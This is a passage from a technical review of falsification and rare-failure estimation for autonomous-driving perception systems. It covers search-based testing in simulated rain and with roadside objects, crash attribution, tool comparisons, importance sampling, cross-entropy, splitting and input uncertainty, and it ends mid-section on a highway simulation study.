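Random sampling did well for a method that doesn't use earlier results to guide its search. In lighter rain it found failures in about 27 scenes, compared with 39 for tree search, but it took only two-thirds of the time. With equal time, it could have done 50% more runs. If 77.9% of scenes produced no failure in the original set of independent runs, we would expect at least 0.779^1.5, or 69%, to produce none in the larger set. Random sampling could therefore have found failures in at most about 31% of scenes, almost as many as tree search. In heavy rain, the same calculation gives at most about 35%, still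 well below tree search's 51.2%.

The advantage in heavy rain therefore looks real. Tree search found failures there in at least 32 scenes where random sampling had found none. The reason isn't obvious from the reward, which gives the same penalty to every run that ends without a failure, even a near miss. Until the first failure, the program has only the likelihood of the rain to guide it. A score that measured how close the tracker came to losing a vehicle might have helped more.

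The attack on the detector had the highest failure rate, but its disturbances were much less plausible. It removed about 8% of the lidar points on the vehicle involved in the failure, while the rain searches removed far less than 1%. The missing points did not have to resemble the effect of any weather. Delecki and colleagues conclude that such aggressive disturbances are unlikely to occur on a real road. A tester who can change the input in any way can easily produce a high failure rate, so the rates mean little unless the reader also knows which disturbances produced them.

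The difference between tree search and the attack was clearer in a separate test on one vehicle. Delecki and colleagues hand-picked a car that was turning left while partly hidden, and gave each lidar point on it an independent 10% chance of disappearing. Tree search found a case in which removing 15 points from a single frame turned the detected heading by almost 180 degrees, so CoverNet predicted that the car would drive off in the opposite direction. The attack removed 112 points, some from every frame, and the detector never found the car.

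Under this model, each extra missing point makes a particular pattern nine times less likely, so the most likely failure is the one with the fewest points missing. That failure may not be typical, since the model would remove an average of 20 points per frame from a car with 200 points. There are far more ways to lose many points than a few, so the individually less likely patterns, like the van scenarios, may together account for most of the risk.

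The results also depended on which failures counted. When tracking and prediction failures both counted, every failure that any method found was a tracking failure, because the tracker lost vehicles before the predictions could fail. Delecki and colleagues then counted only prediction failures, in lighter rain. Tree search found them in 29.3% of scenes, random sampling in 21.9%, and the attack in none. In one scene, a vehicle in the next lane pulled straight ahead, but in the simulated rain it seemed to be turning into the test car's path, which might have made a real car brake hard for no reason.

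None of these failures led to a crash, because the scenes were recordings and the test car followed its recorded path regardless of the software's output. Many of the lost tracks may have been harmless, like most of the errors that Kaul and colleagues rescored. To find out which lost tracks matter, testers have to let the car respond to the software's output.

### Ordinary objects beside the road

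In a simulated drive, perception errors can change what the car does next. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) used simulated drives to test version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system, an earlier version of which Piazzoni and colleagues had used. Its program could change the scene only by placing everyday objects such as rubbish bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants beside the road.

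Each layout had to satisfy 12 rules, which Sun and colleagues took from Singapore's regulations on street works and tree planting and from waste companies' guidelines. For example, bins may not block a road or footpath, and trees must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post. When Sun and colleagues placed seven objects at random in front of the car, only 1.6% of the layouts satisfied every rule.

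Sun and colleagues took their requirements from 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could check, and identified 82 separate ways of breaking them. Their program starts from a random layout and alters each object in turn. After each run it measures how much the change moved the car towards or away from a violation, and it starts the next round from the most influential change.

Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. In most cases it hesitated or failed to start moving. It sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to cross, or mistook two bins close together for a vehicle. In the most dangerous case, the arrangement of the bins apparently overloaded the part of the software that reads traffic lights, and the car treated a red light as green.

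With seven objects, the program caused Apollo to commit an average of 19.75 of the 82 violations per round. Apollo committed 7 with no added objects, so the objects can't account for all the violations. One object raised the average to 13.25, and the other six together raised it by about the same amount. Sun and colleagues compared their program with a genetic algorithm, which creates new layouts from the most successful old ones, under the same rules and with the same budget of 620 runs. The genetic algorithm averaged 18.25 with seven objects, and the two methods' results overlapped from round to round. The researchers did not test random layouts that obey the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much either search gained over random sampling.

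Sun and colleagues repeated each failure at least three times, so the failures are unlikely to be chance glitches. But a failure caused by overload may depend on the computer running the test, and they ran Apollo on a desktop machine. They kept average delays below 0.1 seconds and acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out effects of the test environment.

### Tracing a crash to perception

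A simulated car can crash because of a fault in any part of its driving system. For example, the detector may miss another vehicle, or the planner may fail to respond to a correct warning. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a search that distinguishes these faults. They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator on scenarios such as merging onto a highway and turning left at a junction.

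Wang and colleagues judge each part of the chain by the information that reached it. For perception, they compare the detected boxes with the true positions in the simulator. For prediction, they compare each predicted path with the vehicle's true path, shifted by the error in its detected position, so that perception errors aren't counted as prediction errors. They count a planning error only if the planned path runs into the predicted path of a detected object, and a control error if the car fails to follow the plan. They attribute a crash to perception if perception was the only part to err in the last half-second.

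The program then searches for crashes of this kind, using a score that rises with perception errors and falls with errors elsewhere. In three hours on each of four scenarios, it found an average of 55.3 crashes due to perception alone, compared with 7.7 for random scenarios and 18.3 for the best existing tool. In one of these crashes, the car was turning left and the detector placed the surrounding vehicles too far to the left. The planner's input therefore showed a safe gap, and the car kept accelerating.

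Wang and colleagues checked the attribution by rerunning each crash and replacing the detector's output with the true positions from the moment of its first error. This prevented the crash in 89.2% of cases, which is good evidence that the perception error was necessary for most of these crashes. Perception may not be the only part worth fixing, though, because a more cautious planner might have avoided the same crashes.

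The half-second window may miss the most important kind of failure. In the calculation by Salay and colleagues, a car hit a stopped vehicle after failing to detect it for 1.4 seconds. If the detector finds the vehicle half a second before impact, perception works perfectly throughout the window, and the crash won't count as a perception failure. The published score also averages over the objects that the software detected, so an object it missed completely might not raise the score at all.

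Many crashes have no single cause. In a preliminary test, one existing search tool produced 98 collisions and another produced 265. More than one part of the system had erred in 47 of the first tool's collisions and 190 of the second's, while perception alone was responsible for only 9 and 6. The 55.3 crashes therefore give engineers clean examples to study, but they don't indicate what share of crashes perception causes.

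Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding random errors to the detected boxes in drives that had gone well. The smallest errors led to a failure in 3% of drives and the largest in 19%. So a search that scores only the detector would return many errors that do not make the car fail.

These experiments provide little evidence about very rare failures. Each random scenario took Pylot about three and a half minutes, so a three-hour session covered only about 50. Four such sessions found 7.7 perception crashes, or about one for every 26 random scenarios. The comparison shows that a search can find common failures faster than random testing, but finding these is much easier than finding a failure that occurs once in a million miles.

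### How far search tools differ

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests search tools on the same simulated systems and requirements. The systems are controllers, such as an automatic gearbox and a line of cars following each other, so the results are about search in general, not perception. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues compared eight tools and random sampling. Each had ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

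The tools' results differed widely, and their ranking changed with the requirement. One gearbox requirement is that the car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Under another, if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. Both requirements can be violated, and for six of the methods, the table shows how many attempts found a violation.

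| Method | Speed below 120 | Speed below 50 at low engine speed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO (searches a cheap imitation of the system) | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ATheNA (adds scoring rules written by an engineer) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ForeSee (tree search over the parts of the requirement) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
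| GLLMPro (a language model proposes the inputs) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

GLLMPro violated the first requirement in its first simulation every time. It gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the names of the inputs, so the model could probably infer that full throttle without braking would violate it. Random sampling almost never holds the throttle open long enough. On the second requirement, random sampling beat three of the more elaborate tools.

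Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The teams ran their tools on their own computers, and some tuned them to each problem. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered the systems to write its scoring rules, but the tool still failed to find a violation of the first requirement in all ten attempts. ATheNA, ARIsTEO and random sampling each ran 15,000 simulations without finding a violation, even though the requirement was false.

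### What a failed search means

One valid failure refutes the claim that the system never fails. To be valid, the failure has to occur under conditions the claim covers and break the requirement as written. If the claim is about the real car, the failure also has to occur outside the simulator, which road and track tests can check. To refute the weaker claim that the system fails less than once in a million miles, the tester also needs to know how probable such failures are.

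A directed search that finds no failures doesn't establish a failure probability. If 2,000 random draws from the base distribution produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure probability below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Running a directed search 2,000 times without a failure doesn't support such a bound, because the program chooses each run based on earlier ones instead of drawing it from the base distribution. The directed search may still be the more demanding test, since in Delecki and colleagues' heavy-rain experiments it found failures in dozens of scenes where random runs had produced none.

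We can work out what a failed search is worth if we know how often the search would find a failure that was there. Call this chance *d*, and assume that the search raises no false alarms. Then

odds that a failure exists after the search = odds before × (1 − *d*).

If *d* = 0.8, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a failure exists from 50% to about 17%. If *d* = 0.1, the probability falls only to 47%. For the first gearbox requirement, ForeSee's *d* was about 0.8 and ATheNA's was close to zero. These values are known only because other tools had already shown that the requirement was false. Nobody can measure *d* for an unknown failure, and results on known failures probably overstate it, because known failures are the ones that some search was able to find.

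Running the same search again may not help much. Ten attempts by ATheNA were hardly better than one because they all shared the same weakness. Using a different kind of search or varying more kinds of disturbance is likely to help more. Delecki and colleagues varied only rain, and Sun and colleagues varied only roadside objects, so neither search could have found that a detector misses people pushing bicycles, however long it ran.

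Some tools attach a statistical guarantee to their results. One competitor, Part-X, estimates the share of possible inputs that would cause a failure. For a requirement on the distance between two cars, it found no failure in ten attempts and gave an upper bound of zero on this share at 95% confidence, but ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten attempts. On another requirement about the cars, Part-X found failures in all ten attempts and still gave an upper bound of zero. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth. Failing inputs can evidently make up so small a share that the estimate misses them. Even a correct bound on this share would be a bound on the probability of failure only if all inputs were equally likely in use.

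### Retesting after a repair

Engineers usually respond to a failure by changing the software and rerunning the failing scenario. If the car now passes, the repair worked for that scenario. The pass is little evidence about failures that the search did not find, because the engineers designed the repair around the failures they already knew about.

Suppose a search finds 5 of the 30 variants in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The engineers add those five scenes to the training data, and the retrained detector passes all five. This result doesn't show whether the detector learned to recognise half-hidden pedestrians in rain, in which case the other 25 variants are probably safe too, or learned only the details of the five scenes. Retraining also doesn't fix failures with a different cause, such as the bicycle on the unlit road, and it may have introduced new ones.

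To distinguish the two explanations, testers need scenarios that the engineers did not use for the repair. They can hold back some of the failures they find and test the repaired system on them, which shows whether the repair extends to other failures of the same kind. They can also run a fresh search on the repaired system with at least the original budget. If that search finds nothing, failures may still remain, and the search may be less able to find them than before if the repair removed only the failures that this method finds easily.

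Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing to find failures introduced by a software update. It runs the old and new software side by side in two copies of the simulator, starting from the same seeds. The search program receives a bonus if the new version fails and an equal penalty if the old one does, so it looks for likely situations in which only the new version fails. This is more efficient than searching the new version alone and then checking each failure against the old one. The method can show that an update made something worse, but it misses failures that both versions share, including any that the update was meant to fix but didn't.

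## How importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is naive Monte Carlo, in which testers draw scenarios from the base distribution, run them and count the failures. Importance sampling can need far fewer runs, but its estimate can look precise and still be much too low.

### The cost of counting failures

Suppose a system fails with probability *P*, and testers run *N* random scenarios. The fraction that fail equals *P* on average, with a standard deviation of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). When *P* is small, testers care about the relative error, which is this standard deviation divided by *P*. An error of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters if *P* is 1 in 10, but it makes the estimate useless if *P* is 1 in a million.

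When *P* is small, the relative error is about 1/√(*NP*). To reach a relative error of *e*, as O'Kelly and colleagues show, testers need roughly

*N* ≈ 1/(*P* *e*²).

Running *N* scenarios that each fail with probability *P* produces *NP* failures on average, so estimating *P* with a relative error of *e* requires about 1/*e*² failures. That means 100 failures for a 10% error and 10,000 for a 1% error, however rare the failures are.

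An artificial example with a known answer lets us check each method. The only disturbance is a number *X*, such as the error in a measured distance, that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails when *X* is above 4. From tables of the normal distribution, the failure probability *P* is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 32,000.

Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% error. Simulated drives by Wang and colleagues took three and a half minutes each, and at that rate one computer would need 21 years to finish the runs.

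### Weighting each failure

Suppose a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across an unlit road in 1 of every 20,000 real crossings, but testers include this situation in 1 of every 10 simulated crossings. It is then 2,000 times as common in simulation as in reality, so they should count each failure in it as 1/2,000 of a failure.

In importance sampling, testers draw *n* scenarios from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the base distribution *p*, and correct for the difference by giving each failing scenario *x* the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by *n*.

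The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment is the true probability. The contribution of each failing scenario to that average is its weight times the chance of drawing it, and *q* cancels:

∫ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x* = *P*, with both integrals over the failing scenarios.

This works only if *q* gives some probability to every failure that can happen under *p*. A failure that testers can never draw from *q* contributes nothing to the estimate.

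How many runs testers need depends on how much the weights vary. The variance of a single run is

∫ *p*(*x*)²/*q*(*x*) d*x* − *P*²,

where the integral again covers the failing scenarios. The first term becomes very large if *q* is small somewhere that *p* is not.

The best possible proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures, *q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*P* for failing scenarios and zero for all others. Every draw would then fail with a weight of *P*, so a single run would give the right answer. Testers can't use this proposal, because calculating the weights requires *P*, the number they are trying to find. They instead look for a distribution that resembles it and that they can write down.

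A simple choice for the example is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The weight of a failure at *x* is then e^(8 − 4*x*), which is about 1/3,000 at *x* = 4 and 1/160,000 at *x* = 5. Half of the draws fail, and the variance of a single run is about 4.5*P*². Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 4.5/0.1² = 450 runs instead of 3.2 million. At the same three and a half minutes per run, that is 26 hours.

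### A second failure region

Suppose the system also fails when *X* is below −3.9, which has a probability of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. The total failure probability rises to 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. Testers who don't know about the second region will keep using the proposal centred on 4.

That proposal would produce a value below −3.9 about once in 700 trillion draws, so in 10,000 runs the testers will almost certainly see failures only above 4. Their estimate will be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of around 2% and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3.0 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is about 70 standard errors above that estimate.

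The estimate is still unbiased. A draw just below −3.9 would have a weight of nearly 18 billion, and over enough repetitions such draws would make up for all the estimates that were too low. But no one will run enough repetitions to see one. The true variance is so large that reducing the error to 10% would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ runs, compared with 1.25 million for naive Monte Carlo. Testers can't see this variance in their results, because they calculate the standard error from the runs they have, and none of those landed in the second region.

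Naive Monte Carlo is unlikely to miss the failures below −3.9, because 100,000 draws from the base distribution have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

The theorem by Arief and colleagues on proposals that miss a failure region applies to this example. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of that work, explains that an importance sampler needs to cover every dominating point. These points are the most likely failures in each part of the failure region, here 4 and −3.9. If the testers knew both, they could draw half their scenarios from a normal distribution centred on each and estimate the full probability with a 10% error in about 470 runs.

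Having many failure regions is no great obstacle in itself, but it is difficult to know where they all are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can occur even when the proposal has made failures much more frequent. A high failure rate under the proposal is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

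### The cross-entropy method

With a real driving system, testers usually don't know where the failures are, so they have to learn a proposal from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method does this by moving the proposal towards failure in stages. It needs a score for how dangerous each run was, such as the shortest time to collision.

1. Choose a family of distributions for the proposal, such as normal distributions, and start with one close to the base distribution.
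2. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, run them and score them.
3. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 10%. If more than that share have already failed, keep all the failures.
4. Weight the runs kept by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and fit the next proposal to them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the runs kept are all failures, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

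The fit in step 4 aims to find the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the ideal proposal and itself. The weights correct for the runs coming from a distorted distribution. Without them, the proposal would drift towards scenarios that are dangerous but very improbable.

In the original example, where failures occur only above 4, the method takes three rounds. The table is for large batches, a 10% cut-off, and normal proposals with the standard deviation fixed at 1.

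| Round | Centre of the proposal | Lowest value kept | Centre of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

The final proposal is about as good as the one centred on 4, and also needs about 450 runs for a 10% error. Finding it did not require knowing in advance where the failures were.

O'Kelly and colleagues used this method for highway traffic, usually with a cut-off between 1% and 20%. They moved the proposal only part of the way towards each new fit. For the final estimate, they chose the round whose worst runs were most dangerous, because this consistently worked better than using the last round.

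The method can still miss a failure region. A single normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't concentrate on failures both above 4 and below −3.9. The weighted average of those failures is about −0.8, where nothing fails, so a proposal centred there would help little. If a batch includes dangerous runs on only one side, the proposal may shift toward that side and leave the other out of the estimate.

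Arief and colleagues compared methods on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and a known answer. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the apparent error was below 5% for most settings. The method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but a tester has to choose the number of components without knowing how many failure regions there are.

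In a harder problem, failure meant lying outside a five-dimensional ball, and the most likely failures formed a continuous surface. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all underestimated the probability of failure, although the larger mixtures came closer.

A learned proposal can do even worse when a scenario has many time steps. In one lane-change test in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024), the cross-entropy method estimated a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a violation that occurred in 0.36% of ordinary simulations. Its learned proposal produced more failures as training went on, but the estimate kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the proposal had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures.

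Fitting the proposal too closely to the failures can also give the estimate infinite variance. If the method could adjust the standard deviation as well as the mean, the best normal fit to the failures above 4 would have a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. This distribution matches most of the failures, but its density falls so quickly above them that the weights grow without limit. The practical effect is small here, because less than 2% of the failure probability lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, but it could be larger with many disturbances.

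*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) deals with this problem by constraining how the proposal's spread can change. Another approach is to use a heavy-tailed proposal, which puts more draws far from its centre. In a test with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a light-tailed proposal missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavy-tailed one was more likely to find it.

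### Mixing in draws from the base distribution

Testers can guard against very large weights by drawing some of their scenarios from the base distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended a proposal of the form

*q*_α(*x*) = α*p*(*x*) + (1 − α)*q*(*x*),

where α is the share of base draws. Since *q*_α(*x*) is never smaller than α*p*(*x*), no weight can exceed 1/α. If 10% of the draws come from the base distribution, for instance, the largest possible weight is 10, instead of the 18 billion in the two-region example.

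Mixing in draws from the base distribution adds little error if the original proposal was good. Hesterberg tested this on a normal variable with a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold. A proposal centred on the threshold reduced the variance 37-fold compared with naive sampling. Mixing in 10% of base draws raised the mean squared error by about a tenth, and mixing in 50% nearly doubled it. He generally took between 10% and 50% of draws from the base distribution.

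Mixing also helps when testers want several results from the same runs. The proposal that worked so well for the rare event increased by a factor of 1,433 the variance of Hesterberg's estimate of the variable's ordinary average. A tester who wanted both a car's crash probability and its average braking would have the same problem.

If the original proposal missed a failure region, mixing prevents the worst outcome but doesn't make the estimate efficient. The table shows the number of runs needed for a true relative error of 10% in the artificial example.

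| Share of base draws | Failures above 4 only | Failures above 4 and below −3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10% | 510 | 7.6 million |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100% (naive Monte Carlo) | 3.2 million | 1.25 million |

With two regions, even the 50% mixture needs more runs than naive Monte Carlo, because only the base draws reach the region below −3.9, and they reach it as rarely as in ordinary random testing. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that, in general, a mixture's variance can't be much higher than that of naive sampling but may be far higher than that of a good proposal.

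A test of ordinary size can still give a misleading answer. In 10,000 runs, with 10% drawn from the base distribution, the testers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing a failure below −3.9. They would most likely see none and report about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ as before, with a small standard error. If they did see one, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 0.001, about 13 times the true value. The standard error would also jump, so the testers would have reason to distrust the estimate and could add a second component to the proposal.

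Draws from the base distribution also let testers bound the probability of failures they have missed. If 300,000 draws produce no failure outside the known regions, the rule of three puts that probability below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This bound needs no assumption about where those failures are, but it takes hundreds of times more runs than the 450 used for importance sampling.

Statisticians have also derived error bounds for importance sampling with a finite number of runs. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) covers learned proposals mixed with a fixed distribution. One part of its variance bound grows as the fixed distribution's share, α, shrinks, and another grows as α rises, so choosing α involves a trade-off. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with finite-sample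 guarantees and discusses general tools such as Hoeffding's inequality.

Hoeffding's inequality is too weak to use directly. It needs only a limit on the size of each weighted result, which the mixture provides. But with weights of up to 10, it would take about 1.5 trillion runs to show with 95% confidence that the true probability is no more than 1 in 100,000 above the estimate. Practical guarantees need more information, such as a reliable limit on the variance, and the variance is hard to know if the runs miss a failure region.

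### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps towards it and estimates the chance of each step given the previous one, without using weights. For a pedestrian crossing, the steps might be that the car comes within 10 metres of her, then 5, then 2, and then hits her. The product of these four probabilities is the probability of a collision.

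Innes and Ramamoorthy use an adaptive version, in which the results determine the steps. The program starts with *N* ordinary simulations and scores each by how close it came to failure. It discards the *K* safest runs and uses the score at the cut-off as the next threshold. To replace a discarded run, it copies one of the survivors up to the moment that run first crossed the threshold, then simulates the rest again with new random disturbances. All *N* runs have now crossed the threshold, and the program repeats the process until the threshold reaches failure. The estimate is

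[(*N* − *K*₁)/*N*] × [(*N* − *K*₂)/*N*] × … × the share of the final runs that fail,

where *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are the numbers discarded at each stage.

Suppose the failure probability is again 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. A tester starts with 1,000 runs and, in each round, replaces the safest 900 with new ones. After four rounds, the runs represent the most dangerous 1 in 10,000, and about 317 of them will end in failure. The estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, from 4,600 full or partial simulations. If the new runs were independent, the relative error would be about 20%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 18,000 simulations. That is far more than the 450 needed with a well-placed proposal, but this method doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are.

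Like tree search, the method suits failures that build up over time, but it requires a simulator that can save its state and restart from it.

Splitting can also miss failure regions, because it keeps only the runs that look dangerous early. Suppose the score is the distance to the pedestrian, and runs with the parked van come close to her sooner than runs with the bicycle. The program may then discard all the bicycle runs before any fail. Copying makes this worse, since after several rounds most runs may descend from a few early ones and share their conditions. In the two-region test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

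The estimate converges to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that there is no guaranteed bound on its error for a fixed number of runs. They also found that results depended on how many runs the program discarded at each stage. For their rarest violation, discarding too few or too many often left every run with the same score, so the program had no basis for choosing which to copy.

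Some methods combine splitting with a learned proposal. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) does this for systems with several failure modes. Like the cross-entropy method, these methods depend on early runs to locate the failures.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), treats every scenario as a possible failure unless tests have shown it to be safe, then estimates the total probability of those possible failures. Uncertainty about which scenarios are safe therefore raises the estimate. If the possible failures include every real one, their total probability can't be lower than the true failure probability.

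To rule out failures in scenarios they have not run, the testers must assume that making any disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. Arief and colleagues call this assumption orthogonal monotonicity. If a car passes with 10 mm of rain per hour and a given level of sensor noise, it must also pass with less rain, less noise or both, so the testers don't need to run those milder scenarios.

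The two-region example meets this assumption on each side of zero. Suppose the most extreme passing tests are at 3.8 and −3.7. Everything between them must be safe, so failures can lie only above 3.8 or below −3.7. The bound is therefore the probability of those two regions, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a little over twice the true failure probability of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. If the testers had never tried a negative value, every negative value would count as a possible failure and the bound would be about 50%, which would be useless for a safety decision but wouldn't mislead anyone into thinking the system was safe.

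With many disturbances, the boxes form a jagged boundary with thousands of corners, and a proposal that covers every corner is inefficient. Deep-PrAE smooths the boundary in two stages.

In the first stage, the testers collect passing and failing scenarios with any search method and train a small neural network to tell them apart. They then lower the network's threshold for classifying a scenario as a failure until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely within the cleared boxes. In the second stage, an optimizer finds the dominating points of the region classified as failures. The testers draw scenarios from a mixture with one component at each dominating point and estimate the region's probability by importance sampling. The second stage requires no further runs of the driving system because the network defines the region.

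The guarantee also covers sampling error, so at a chosen level of confidence, the result will be no more than a small percentage below the true probability. Besides monotonicity, the guarantee requires that the testers know the base distribution and that it has light tails, as a normal distribution does. They also need its mathematical form to find the dominating points, which is hard to work out for many distributions with several variables.

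The bound was tight in some experiments. For a random walk over ten steps, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. In the two-dimensional problem, the cross-entropy method with one normal distribution had given half the true value, but Deep-PrAE produced valid bounds from the same runs. Upper bounds computed from the boxes alone, without the neural network, were up to 100 times looser.

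Keeping the bound tight becomes much harder as the number of disturbances grows. Suppose a car passes a test in which every disturbance is at its 90th percentile, and the disturbances are independent. With one disturbance, passing rules out failure in 90% of scenarios. With 15, that share falls to 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, and with 100 it falls to about 1 in 38,000. A camera image has far more than 100 values that can vary, so the share would be smaller still.

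In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, a talk on this work, Arief (2025) acknowledged that the bound is loose in high dimensions and that it may be hard to guarantee that the enlarged set contains every failure. He recommended the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when testers need an accurate failure rate.

For learned perception, the more basic problem is the assumption that failures are monotone. This is reasonable for a car following another vehicle, where harder braking by the vehicle ahead is nearly always more dangerous. It is less reasonable for detectors, since one that passes a test in heavy rain may still fail in drizzle. The method would then exclude a real failure, and its upper bound on the failure probability could be too low. Arief and colleagues suggest that testers might learn transformed variables in which failures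 are monotone, but they leave this to future work.

### Errors in the base distribution

Even a perfect sampling method gives the failure probability only under the base distribution that the testers assumed. Suppose a car fails to stop for 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in fog and 1 in a million otherwise. If *f* is the share of crossings that take place in fog, the failure probability is

*P* = *f* × 0.001 + (1 − *f*) × 0.000001.

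| Share of crossings in fog | Failures per million crossings |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 3% | 31 |

If the testers assume that the share of fog is 1% when it is really 3%, they will report 11 failures per million instead of 31. A billion more runs would only bring their estimate closer to 11, because runs improve the estimates of the failure rates with and without fog but don't correct the assumed share of fog.

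Errors in the spread of a disturbance can have an even larger effect. In the original example, suppose the standard deviation of *X* is 1.1 instead of 1. This 10% error would be hard to notice in ordinary data, but it makes values above 4 more than four times as likely.

Measuring how often a rare condition occurs takes as many samples as estimating an equally rare failure by naive Monte Carlo. If 1% of crossings are in fog, measuring that share with a 10% relative error takes about 1/(0.01 × 0.1²), or 10,000, recorded crossings. Weather records can show how often fog occurs, but nobody keeps comparable records of pedestrians pushing bicycles along unlit roads. Testers also need to know how often conditions occur together. If 10% of crossings are on unlit roads, treating fog and unlit roads as independent implies that 0.1% of crossings involve both. If most foggy crossings are on unlit country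 roads, the true figure could be almost ten times higher.

*Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) separates the variance of an estimate into two parts. Simulation uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs and shrinks with more runs. Input uncertainty comes from the limited data used to estimate the base distribution, and more runs don't reduce it. The usual confidence interval includes only simulation uncertainty, so it will contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level implies.

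Suppose testers record 400 crossings and 4 of them are in fog. The observed share is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Even if the testers knew the exact failure rates with and without fog, the overall failure probability could still range from 4 to 26 per million.

To measure this uncertainty, Huang and colleagues use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again. In its simplest form, testers draw a new set of 400 crossings at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and fit a new base distribution to it. They do this hundreds of times to see how much the estimated failure probability varies. Huang and colleagues avoid running new simulations for each distribution by reusing the original runs and multiplying each weight by the ratio of the scenario's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old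 one. If a resampled set contained twice as many foggy crossings, for instance, each failure in fog would count double.

If the testers publish their runs and weights, a regulator who disagrees with their estimate of how often fog occurs can use the same reweighting to recalculate the failure probability without running more simulations.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable with very little data. When Huang and colleagues fitted a simple distribution to 10 observations, intervals that should have contained the true parameter 95% of the time did so in only 85% to 92% of trials. With 100 observations, they did so in 94% to 95%. The ratios can become extremely large when the data are poor, which Huang and colleagues treat as a sign that the base distribution is unreliable.

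The method also assumes that the testers chose the right kind of distribution and that their data came from the conditions in which the car will be used. If they recorded all 400 crossings in summer and none was in fog, none of the resampled sets will contain fog. The bootstrap will then show no uncertainty about fog, and the estimate will be 1 failure per million.

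## Simulation studies that estimate how often driving systems and detectors fail

Early studies that applied the cross-entropy method to cars used simple two-dimensional scenes in which one car followed another or changed lanes. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used the method to test a complete simulated driving system that turned camera images and lidar readings into steering and throttle commands. Later researchers have studied failures of the detector itself and more reliable ways of sampling.

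### Six cars on a simulated highway

The simulator reproduced about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The base distribution came from US government recordings of human drivers on that road. The system under test controlled one car, and software trained to imitate those drivers controlled five others. At the start of each run, the simulator placed the cars at random within a 40-metre stretch, at speeds of 36 to 72 km/h and at angles of up to 3.6 degrees from straight ahead.

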